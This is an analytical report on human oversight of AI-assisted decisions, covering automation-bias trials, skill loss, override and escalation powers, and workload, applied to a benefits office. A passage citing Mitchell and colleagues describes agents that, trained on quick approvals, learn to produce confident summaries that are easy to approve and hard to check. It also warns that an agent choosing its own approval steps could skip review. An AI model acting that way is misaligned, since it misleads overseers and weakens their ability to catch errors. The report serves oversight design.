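Recent trials show that doctors can still make mistakes after a course in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

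Doctors who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations had none. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Use of the model was optional, but about 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

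Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. Still, an employer can't treat a certificate from such a course as proof that someone will catch errors.

In the follow-up trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in using AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light that the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

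The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, because the benchmark figure was the same for right and wrong recommendations, but the trial only tested the two together. The light is also another machine output that doctors could defer to, and it would be green if all the models made the same mistake.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that getting people to verify a system's output is more promising than explaining the output to them. Explanations could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Earlier reviews it cites found that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to check.

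The second step of the programme can therefore be short. Reviewers will probably benefit more from an afternoon learning which documents the system ignores and how to open them quickly than from a week learning how machine learning works. If the insurer's letter takes a minute to load, the office should fix that before it pays for more training.

### Rehearsing an override and an escalation

A reviewer who notices an error must also be able to act on it. The manager in the Dutch regulator's example could spot a mistaken alert but could not correct it, which an hour's rehearsal would have prevented. In the rehearsal, the trainee takes a case like the cook's, rejects the system's recommendation, writes down the reason, and checks that the payment system shows the rent going out.

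Reviewers need to practise escalation because they may not notice that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people could decline to give a judgement. In one, people declined 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the 1% to only 7%, although across the experiments it also made people more likely to override the advice.

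In some practice cases, the right response should therefore be to ask someone. For example, an insurer's payment might cover both ruined furniture, which the rules disregard, and lost wages, which they may count. These experiments did not test rehearsal, so the main argument for it is that it costs little.

The entry test comes last and uses closed cases, with and without the recommendation showing. The Berlin experiments provide weak evidence that such a test helps. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute test of their manual skill, and 20% of those who had not experienced a failure followed the wrong diagnosis. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, where students practised by hand but had no stated pass mark, 74% did. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the test may not have contributed to the lower rate.

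A better reason for testing trainees is to find out what they still need to practice. Those who struggle when the recommendation is hidden need more unaided practice, while those who decide well alone but defer to the recommendation when they see it need more practice on cases the system gets wrong.

### The heart-sound trial of November 2026

A common proposal is to make reviewers record their own view before they see the recommendation, so that it updates an existing judgement instead of shaping it from the start. A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 found no overall benefit from this.

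Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, recruited 48 German-speaking participants, of whom 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers describe all 48 as physicians, including the students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using two visual displays and an AI recommendation. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in earlier validation as 96%.

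The researchers had in fact scripted the recommendations, which were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In those last ten, the sound and picture also came from different recordings, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording and rated their confidence first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

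Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first made no difference overall, but in the last block the participants who judged first did worse than the others, with 52% correct against 65%. Their unaided first answers had not become significantly less accurate, so from the second block onwards they would have done better by ignoring the AI. In the first block, the two groups' combined accuracy was below the AI's 90%, so human involvement lowered accuracy when the AI worked well. It only partly made up for the AI's errors when the AI worked badly.

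After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers had clearly fallen by the third block, but trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have contributed, though Schlicker and colleagues call this explanation tentative.

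The trial has several limits. Almost half the participants had no professional experience, though experience did not affect the results. Participants had no patient to examine and almost no medical history to consult. The AI also failed unusually quickly and completely, whereas a real system is more likely to fail on a few types of case and keep working on the rest. The last block combined a useless AI with mismatched sound and pictures, so it is unclear which caused the gap between the groups. Each group had only 24 people, which is too few to conclude from that gap that judging first does harm.

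### Why judging first helped in other studies

Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first to help, partly because a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. The Columbia University research also suggested that this could help.

The studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements. People who judged before they saw a wrong AI assessment came closer to what the testimony indicated than people who judged after seeing it. But that comparison used the first group's original judgement, which the AI could not have influenced. Schlicker and colleagues compared final answers, which participants could change after seeing the recommendation. People who judge first may well give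 a better first answer, then abandon it when they see the AI's recommendation.

Other experiments suggest that people often move towards an AI's answer even after forming their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made an estimate moved on average about halfway towards the AI's, whether or not this improved the estimate, and time pressure made the effect stronger. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people whose initial rankings differed most from an AI's moved furthest towards it, even though they rated its advice as less sound than other participants did. This is partly because they had further to move, but their lower opinion of the advice did not stop them from moving.

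Reviewers are often right to change their minds. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when no cited source seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time when one did. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have found the source convincing because the model had already persuaded them.

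Judging first also helps less when the AI is nearly always right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors a customised version of GPT-4 for difficult diagnoses. Doctors who saw its opinion before making their own judgement scored 85% and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. The model alone did at least as well as either group, so doctors who judged first had few AI errors to catch.

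Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' answers influenced the model. In the second group, the doctors pasted their own answers into the model along with the case. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% in the group where the model answered first. An office that wants two independent opinions therefore needs to keep the reviewer's decision out of the system's input.

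Another difference is that a benefits reviewer can look for more evidence, for example by opening the insurer's letter or phoning the cook. A participant in the heart-sound trial who disagreed with the AI could do little except replay the recording.

Suppose a system makes 250 recommendations, 15 of them wrong, and a reviewer judges each case before seeing the recommendation. The reviewer gets 80% of cases right, whether the system is right or wrong. The reviewer's first decision will then conflict with 12 of the 15 wrong recommendations and 47 of the 235 correct ones. The system is therefore right in about four out of five disagreements, and a reviewer who works this out has a good reason to give way. But if the reviewer gives way every time, judging first will not save any claimant from a wrongful stop.

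The office would do better to treat the 59 disagreements as a list of files to reopen. A reviewer could change a first decision only by naming the document or rule that justified the change. At ten minutes per file, this would take about ten hours a month. The office should also keep the first decisions so it can check whether reviewers' changes mostly corrected errors or introduced them.

### How skills fade

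Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer might be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve today's decisions. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, similarly suggest that doctors using AI-assisted stethoscopes should compare the machine's interpretation with what they heard themselves. Both suggestions still need testing over months or years of real work.

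The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced it, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

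The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, so if AI did cause the drop, long practice had not protected them. The study also measured how well people work without the system's help, which is what matters for oversight.

People who rely on AI while they are still learning may never acquire the skill themselves. Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

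*Large language models in emergency medicine education* draws a similar distinction for trainee doctors, who may weaken their own reasoning if they use a model to get answers rather than to reflect on a case. Much of the evidence for that warning comes from opinion pieces and surveys. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* raises the possibility that people don't notice their skills declining. That could easily happen in the benefits office, because the monthly accuracy figures would include the system's contribution.

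Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The agent does the work that used to keep its user in practice. It also produces more plans, records and requests for approval than anyone can read properly. Users therefore start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan, and become less able to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

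They also describe a feedback loop. If developers count quick approvals as successes and train the agent on them, the agent may come to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve and hard to check.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is still going on. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt in time. The first argument is stronger because that difference in the task is lasting.

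Theirs is a position paper with no new measurements, and some of its evidence is developers' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity in essay writers. "Degrades" is therefore more definite than the evidence allows. The benefits reviewers are also less at risk of losing their skills than someone supervising an agent, as long as they still read the files. A reviewer who decides from the summary screen gets hardly more practice than someone who approves an agent's plan without reading it.

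### Where the next experienced reviewers will come from

The benefits office's two veterans learned their job by deciding claims from the file, whereas the first-year reviewers see a recommendation on every case. After ten years at 250 cases a month, each of these reviewers will have handled 30,000 cases but may have decided very few without help. By then, they will be the senior staff to whom newcomers escalate difficult cases.

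The shortage could be worse if the office uses AI for the simple claims newcomers used to learn on, and so hires fewer newcomers. This saves money immediately, but the harm appears only when the veterans retire. The office could then recruit experienced people from elsewhere only if other offices had kept training newcomers.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that an organisation may end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it. This is still a forecast, and it may underestimate how much people learn from reviewing, particularly if they have to read the whole file. But the mammography experiment suggested that a few years' experience does little to help people resist wrong advice. If so, a gap in training would be slow to repair.

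### Regular unaided cases and other remedies

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, move between assisted and unassisted versions of it, and take breaks. They also suggest using seeded cases, which contain a known error, to identify people who need a rest or retraining. They don't specify how much unaided work is enough.

The benefits office could start by hiding the recommendation in 25 of each reviewer's 250 monthly cases. The reviewer would record a decision and a reason, then see the recommendation and discuss any difference with a colleague. Each reviewer would decide 300 cases a year this way. If each case took three extra minutes, that would add 75 minutes of work a month.

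That discussion has to happen before the decision takes effect. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would make five mistakes in 25 cases, whereas the system would make one or two. If nobody checked the reviewer's decisions, the mistakes made while learning would harm claimants and taxpayers. Checking them would also help the office find system errors that the reviewer might have accepted.

Some of the unaided cases should come from outside the 1,000 that the system flags each month, such as ordinary new applications. Otherwise reviewers would practise only on claims already marked as suspicious, and would not learn to notice problems, such as underpayments, for themselves.

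Newcomers need much more than 25 cases a month. They could spend their first six months deciding claims without the system's recommendations, and start reviewing its output only after passing the entry test. This remedy is the closest to how the veterans learned, but it is also the most expensive, because newcomers would work more slowly and a specialist would have to check their decisions.

A later rotation of one month a year without the system would also make it easier to suspend the system. The office may one day have to do this under the AI Act, and managers will be very reluctant if nobody can decide claims without it.

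No one has established how much practice preserves a reviewer's skill, so the office has to measure the effect of the practice it assigns. It could repeat the unaided part of the entry test every six months with new cases, and give more unaided work to anyone whose score falls. With only four reviewers, the office can't determine which schedule works best. A national agency with several hundred reviewers could randomly assign each one to 10, 25 or 50 unaided cases a month and compare their scores after a year.

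## Giving reviewers the power, time and route to reject or escalate

A benefits reviewer may know that a cook's flood insurance payout doesn't count as income and still be unable to save the cook's rent payment. Training can't fix this if a team leader has to approve the override or the caseload leaves no time to open the insurer's letter.

### Four powers to put in writing

The office should give reviewers written authority to change the outcome of a case, send a case back for more information, suspend the system, and report a pattern of errors. An unwritten power may disappear when a new team leader arrives, and a first-year reviewer may not know it exists.

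The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) says the task description should explicitly mention the possibility of overriding the system. It also says operators, the EDPS's word for reviewers, should have "stop-the-line" authority, a formal way to halt the entire system without reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions, but DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that companies can use it too.

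| Power | Who should hold it | If it sits too high | If it sits too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one outcome | The reviewer authorised for that type of claim | Reviewers stop proposing overrides, or a supervisor decides without reading the file | People who can't decide a claim unaided reject correct recommendations |
| Send a case back | The same reviewer, once per case without giving a reason and after that with one | Reviewers decide on incomplete files | Difficult cases go back and forth while claimants wait |
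| Suspend the system | Any reviewer can start a pause; the head of the office decides within a working day whether it continues | Errors continue until a senior person is available | One reviewer's mistaken suspicion keeps the system off for weeks |
| Report a pattern of errors | Every reviewer, to a named analyst who can contact the provider | Each reviewer sees a few errors and nobody adds them up | Reports reach someone who can't get the fault fixed |

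A team leader should not be able to reverse a reviewer's override too easily. A leader who disagrees with an override should have to take over the case, read the file and sign a new decision in their own name. That takes more effort than clicking "reinstate" to restore the system's decision, and the record then shows who decided.

A short pause does little harm, though managers will probably resist letting a first-year reviewer order one. The system makes about 46 recommendations per working day, about three of them wrong, so a one-day pause delays about 43 justified stops by a day. If only the head of the office could order a pause and was away for a week, the system would make about 14 more wrong recommendations in the meantime. The harm stays this small only if payments continue during the pause and reviewers can still decide claims without the system.

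### When a supervisor has to approve

Local managers can stop reviewers from using a power that national rules give them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally override the category. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Advisers also had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override.

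Requiring approval for an override is a milder restriction, and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania is one example. Since August 2016, the county's child welfare staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports suspected abuse or neglect. The tool gives most reports a score from 1 to 20. A call screener then decides whether to "screen in" the report (send it for investigation) or screen it out.

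Under the original rule, the tool labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if it scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Staff still often screened out these reports. They followed the label in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

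A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and display some incorrect scores, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues check whether staff rejected the scores they should have. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the details of the call and the family's records. Most of the incorrect scores were close to the correct ones, so the study can't show how staff would cope with much larger errors.

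The approval rule left screeners with some authority because supervisors often agreed to overrides, but it may have discouraged some screeners from asking. Allegheny County DHS (2024) summarises interviews suggesting that some felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. An office can't measure the effect of such a rule from the share of requests that supervisors grant, because that figure leaves out overrides that reviewers decided not to propose.

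By April 2024, the county had changed the rules. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the default is no investigation. Intake supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. The tool is still in use, according to the Allegheny County DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

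Hiding the number gives a screener less information for challenging the software, since a borderline 18 looks the same as a 20. The low-risk default spares families needless investigations, but a screener who fears for a child has to go against it.

Risk scores don't necessarily dominate case discussions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. They were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, and when they disagreed with one, they cited its reliance on historical data and its lack of context. Allegheny's high-risk default covers only the top of the range, where caseworkers in this study already paid attention. Its low-risk default goes up to 12 out of 20,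 so it also covers the kind of mid-range scores they disregarded.

If the benefits office copied Allegheny's original rule, it would make it harder for reviewers to reject a recommendation, even though rejecting it keeps someone's rent paid. Allegheny had good reason to require a second opinion, because rejecting a high score there could leave a child in danger.

### A risk level that could only go up

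Spain's police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer more violence. Officers had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). A poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describes two forms built with classical statistics, not AI. An officer could raise the risk level the forms produced but could not lower it.

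The rule is sensible in that wrongly lowering a level may leave a woman without protection, whereas wrongly raising it wastes police time. But that time could have protected someone else, and the rule gave officers no way to correct levels that were too high.

The rule also makes agreement hard to interpret. The EDPS cites an external audit in which officers followed VioGén's recommendation in 95% of cases. If the rule applied to those cases, the 95% could include some where the officer thought the level was too high but had no way to say so. An auditor should check which changes the software allowed before treating a high agreement rate as evidence of deference.

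The rule did not always stop officers from lowering the risk level. In September 2020, Spain's Audiencia Nacional, a national court, held the interior ministry responsible for poorly protecting a woman who had reported her husband and asked the Guardia Civil for a protection order. According to Del Pozo Pérez (2023), the algorithm had rated her risk as "low", and the officers recorded it as "not appreciated", a lower level, without making further inquiries. Either the rule did not apply to that assessment or nothing enforced it.

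VioGén is still in use and expanding. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y el Ayuntamiento* (2026), an agreement from March, brings Valencia's local police into the system. However, a new protocol replaced the 2019 one on 30 June 2025, so anyone citing the rule as current should check it against the new text.

### The effort of flagging an error

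A reviewer who can reject the AI's output without permission may still find it easier to agree. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured this with 2,784 participants in the United States, in the experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the rest also had to type in the right one.

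Having to type in the right figure discouraged participants from flagging figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for participants without this extra step, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how often the system is wrong. Beck and colleagues measured performance on seven figures, four of them wrong, whereas only 6% of the recommendations in the benefits office are wrong. If a long override form lowered the office's detection rate and false override rate by five percentage points each, then each month three more claimants would wrongly lose their payments and the office would avoid 47 mistaken overrides. The form would be worth having only if wrongly stopping a payment were less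 than about 16 times as bad as wrongly continuing one.

Requiring reviewers to give a short reason for every decision, whether they accept or reject the system's output, would discourage careless overrides without making agreement the quicker option, though Beck and colleagues did not test this. The office needs these reasons anyway as evidence of a real review. DLA Piper warns that if disagreeing takes more justification than agreeing, a tool meant to support decisions can end up making them, especially when there are many cases.

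Offering half the participants an extra £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the sum was small and most people couldn't win it. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who were sceptical of it were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. The cook's case also involves a rule, so a convenient override button will not help a reviewer who doesn't realise there is anything to override. That reviewer needs time to look into the case and someone to ask.

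### Effective challenge in US banks

Overriding a decision corrects only that decision, so somebody must also be able to make the organisation change the system. Bank regulators in the United States call this "effective challenge". Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how risky a loan is, and a flawed model can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone objects to it.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) recounts that, under guidance from 2011, effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". The people who question a model need a reason to speak up, enough knowledge to judge it correctly, and enough influence for the bank to act on what they find.

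Three federal regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, challengers need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

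The new text keeps competence and influence almost unchanged but replaces incentives with independence. It mentions incentives only as an example of a conflict of interest, where a model's builders and validators want different things. This is a loss, because an employee can be entirely independent of a model's developers and still have good reasons to keep quiet.

The new guidance also has little force, because banks that ignore it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It ties the quality of a validation to its rigour, not to where the validators sit in the organisation. That is reasonable up to a point, but rigour is harder to maintain when the validator's manager owns the model.

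In the benefits office, the standard fits the analyst who monitors the system better than it fits the four reviewers. Suppose the analyst reports the 20 insurance payouts that the system misreads each month, and the provider promises a fix in six months. The analyst has influence if they can get the office to switch off recommendations based on insurance payouts until then. If they can only file the report, the system will misread about 120 more payouts before the fix arrives.

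Experts can advise on a system without having any power over its use. In 2020, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Sometimes the right change is to stop using the system. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into use until the organisation has dealt with the risks. The EDPS doesn't define "frequent", but an office whose reviewers have to catch 60 wrongful stops a month should at least be able to explain why that is acceptable.

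### How much time each case gets

The office's four reviewers each have 30 hours a week for reviewing, or 120 hours between them. The office receives 1,000 recommendations a month, and a month has about 4.3 weeks, so they have about 31 minutes for each recommendation. If 1,000 arrived every week, they would have 7.2 minutes for each.

That is an average, and it leaves less slack than it seems to. Suppose 800 cases are straightforward and take 20 minutes each, while 200 need a telephone call or a missing document and take 75 minutes each. Together they take about 517 of the 520 hours available each month. The remaining three hours have to cover holidays, illness and the 17 hours needed to write a reason for every decision, so the office is already slightly understaffed.

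The reviewers could not properly review 1,000 cases a week. Even if they spent only five minutes on each straightforward case, they would have 16 minutes for each difficult one, which is barely enough time to reach a claimant by phone. The office would need about 17 reviewers to give every case 31 minutes.

The EDPS recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks while they do oversight work. In this office, the maximum might be 12 cases per reviewer per day. If recommendations started arriving at 1,000 a week, or 200 a day, the team would complete 48 a day and the rest would wait. Managers could see the backlog and would have to hire people or use the system less. Without a maximum, the reviewers would probably keep up by reading less, and managers would not see the problem in the monthly figures.

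The EDPS also recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects. Every stopped payment has legal effects, so the office would have to review all 1,000 cases twice, leaving about 15 minutes for each reading. Suppose one reviewer with 31 minutes detects 75% of the wrong recommendations. Two reviewers with half the time each would together detect as many if each detected 50%, they missed errors independently, and either could reject the recommendation. But their mistaken overrides would also add up. The office might do better reserving second readings for claims where someone could lose their home if payments stopped, and hiding the first reader's decision from the second.

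Time makes a careful review possible but doesn't guarantee one. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not.

AI agents can leave reviewers less time for each decision, because they may ask for permission several times while working on a single case. Suppose the office replaced its system with an agent that gathered documents, wrote to claimants and prepared decisions, and that asked for approval five times per claim. The reviewers would receive 5,000 requests a month and have about six minutes for each. Most requests would be for harmless steps, such as opening a bank statement, so reviewers could get used to approving them and do the same when the agent asked to stop a payment. This loss of attention is known as approval fatigue.

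Mitchell and colleagues' warning that agents produce more requests than anyone can read properly applies here. Hiring more reviewers would not make the requests less monotonous. The office could let the agent take easily reversible steps without asking, and require approval only for steps that affect a claimant. If that left one request per claim, reviewers would again have 31 minutes for each. The office should decide which steps need approval, because an agent that chose them itself could skip the review.

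### An escalation route

In some cases, reviewers need help as well as time. For example, a first-year reviewer who doesn't know how to split an insurer's payment between ruined furniture and lost wages needs an answer from someone who does.

The EDPS recommends a formal procedure for resolving disagreements between two reviewers, or between a reviewer and a high-confidence system output. The procedure should include a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management. This helps reviewers who disagree with the system, but not those who are merely unsure. The office's escalation route should be open to both, with a separate route for faults in the system.

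| Step | A doubtful case | A suspected fault in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A document is still missing after one request, the office has no settled answer on a rule, or two reviewers disagree | The team finds the same kind of error three times in a month |
| Recipient | A named specialist in the appeals section, or a named deputy | The analyst who monitors the system, or a named deputy |
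| Deadline | Five working days | One working day for the head of the office to decide on a pause, on the analyst's advice, and ten for the analyst to report |
| While waiting | The payment continues | Reviewers decide the affected claims without the recommendation |
| If nobody answers | The payment continues and the case goes to the head of appeals | The pause continues |
| Feedback | The decision and the reason, to the reviewer | The findings and any fix, to all reviewers |

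Specific triggers for escalation help reviewers who don't want to look incompetent, because asking becomes part of the job if the procedure requires it whenever a rule is unsettled. The trigger for system faults should count errors across the whole team, because one reviewer may spot only two or three misread insurance payouts a month. Even if the team spotted only half of the month's 20, it would normally find three within about seven working days.

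Escalated cases should go to someone outside the reviewer's line of management. Even a well-meaning team leader who has to clear 1,000 cases a month has a reason to prefer the quick answer. The recipient also needs to know the subject, so senior managers are a poor choice for settling disagreements over individual cases. A team leader who hasn't decided a rent-support claim for eight years would settle an argument about lost wages by rank. Senior managers are better placed to decide whether to suspend the system or hire more staff.

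A deadline for answering escalated cases works only if the specialist has time to meet it. If reviewers escalate 4% of 1,000 cases a month and each takes 45 minutes, the specialist needs 30 hours a month for them. If the office adds this work to a full-time job, escalated cases will soon come back late and reviewers will stop sending them.

Whether the claimant keeps being paid during the review matters more than the length of the deadline. If payments stopped while a case waited, asking for help would hurt the claimant, and a reviewer might think it kinder to guess. Continuing the payments is fairly cheap. If rent support averages €140 a week and the specialist takes a week over each of the month's 40 cases, it would cost the office at most €5,600 a month, and less if some of the recommendations were wrong. The office should also promise not to reclaim this money, because claimants would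 otherwise go into debt as a result of its delay.

Feedback is the easiest step to leave out, since the claimant's case is closed by then. In the interviews that Allegheny County DHS summarises, screeners felt that the county discounted their feedback on the tool. They also knew little about how it calculated scores, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. In the benefits office, the specialist could send the reviewer two sentences on how to split the insurer's payment and copy in the other three reviewers. The analyst should reply to every report of a suspected fault, even when there is no fault, because a reviewer who hears nothing may not report again.

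## How rank, targets and blame discourage overrides

A first-year reviewer in the benefits office may still stop the cook's rent payment after reading the insurer's letter, even with a working override button, half an hour per case and a specialist to ask. The reviewer may not want to contradict a team leader who has praised the system, may be behind on a monthly target, or may expect trouble if the override is wrong. People in other jobs faced these pressures long before AI. Aviation has some of the best evidence, because cockpit recorders preserve what junior crew members said and how their captains answered.

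### First officers and captains

In March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of one, a senior instructor at the airline KLM, had started to take off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it was, and the engineer did not press the point.

The following year, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the rest of the crew either had not grasped how serious the fuel shortage was or had failed to convey their concern to the captain.

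In 1994 the board published a review of 37 major accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to monitor or challenge someone else's error. The captain was at the controls in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. One plausible explanation is that captains correct first officers more readily than first officers correct captains. The review covered only accidents, so it can't show how often a first officer's challenge prevented one.

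Airlines responded with crew resource management, training that United introduced in 1981. It teaches junior crew to state a concern plainly, and captains to ask for concerns and act on them. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of such training in 2001. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved better in simulators, but its effect on safety was unclear, partly because accidents are too rare to measure that effect well.

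Rank can also discourage hospital staff from questioning orders. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one of the nurses set out to give it before an observer stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only two of 18 were ready to comply. Knowing the drug and being able to consult colleagues may both have helped the nurses resist. A reviewer of AI decisions who knows the rules and can ask someone for advice has the same advantages.

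Training people to speak up has had mixed results in medicine. In a 2016 randomised experiment by Daniel Raemer and colleagues, practising anaesthetists who had attended a workshop on challenging others spoke up no more in a simulated operation than those who had not. Leaders' attitudes may matter more. The management scholar Amy Edmondson found in the 1990s that better-led hospital teams reported more drug errors, apparently because their members felt safer admitting them. A benefits manager who sees overrides rise under a new team leader should therefore not assume that the reviewers have got worse.

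### When the senior voice is software

A junior reviewer may find it hard to override a system, even though it has no rank and can't take offence as a captain can. A captain may reconsider if a crew member sounds worried, but a system will misread the next insurance payout however often reviewers correct it, unless someone gets it changed. Reviewers have to take their objection to a person, often the manager who chose the system and told the head of the office how much money it would save. To a reviewer on probation, overriding the system may feel like criticising that manager.

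There is little evidence on how much a superior's endorsement increases deference to an AI system. Recent experiments have mostly varied the AI's accuracy, its explanations or the timing of its advice, usually with participants who had no boss watching. The West Point experiment comes closest, because assurances about testing swayed the cadets more than the public. But such an assurance is much weaker than an order from a commanding officer, so the result doesn't show what effect a superior's enthusiasm would have.

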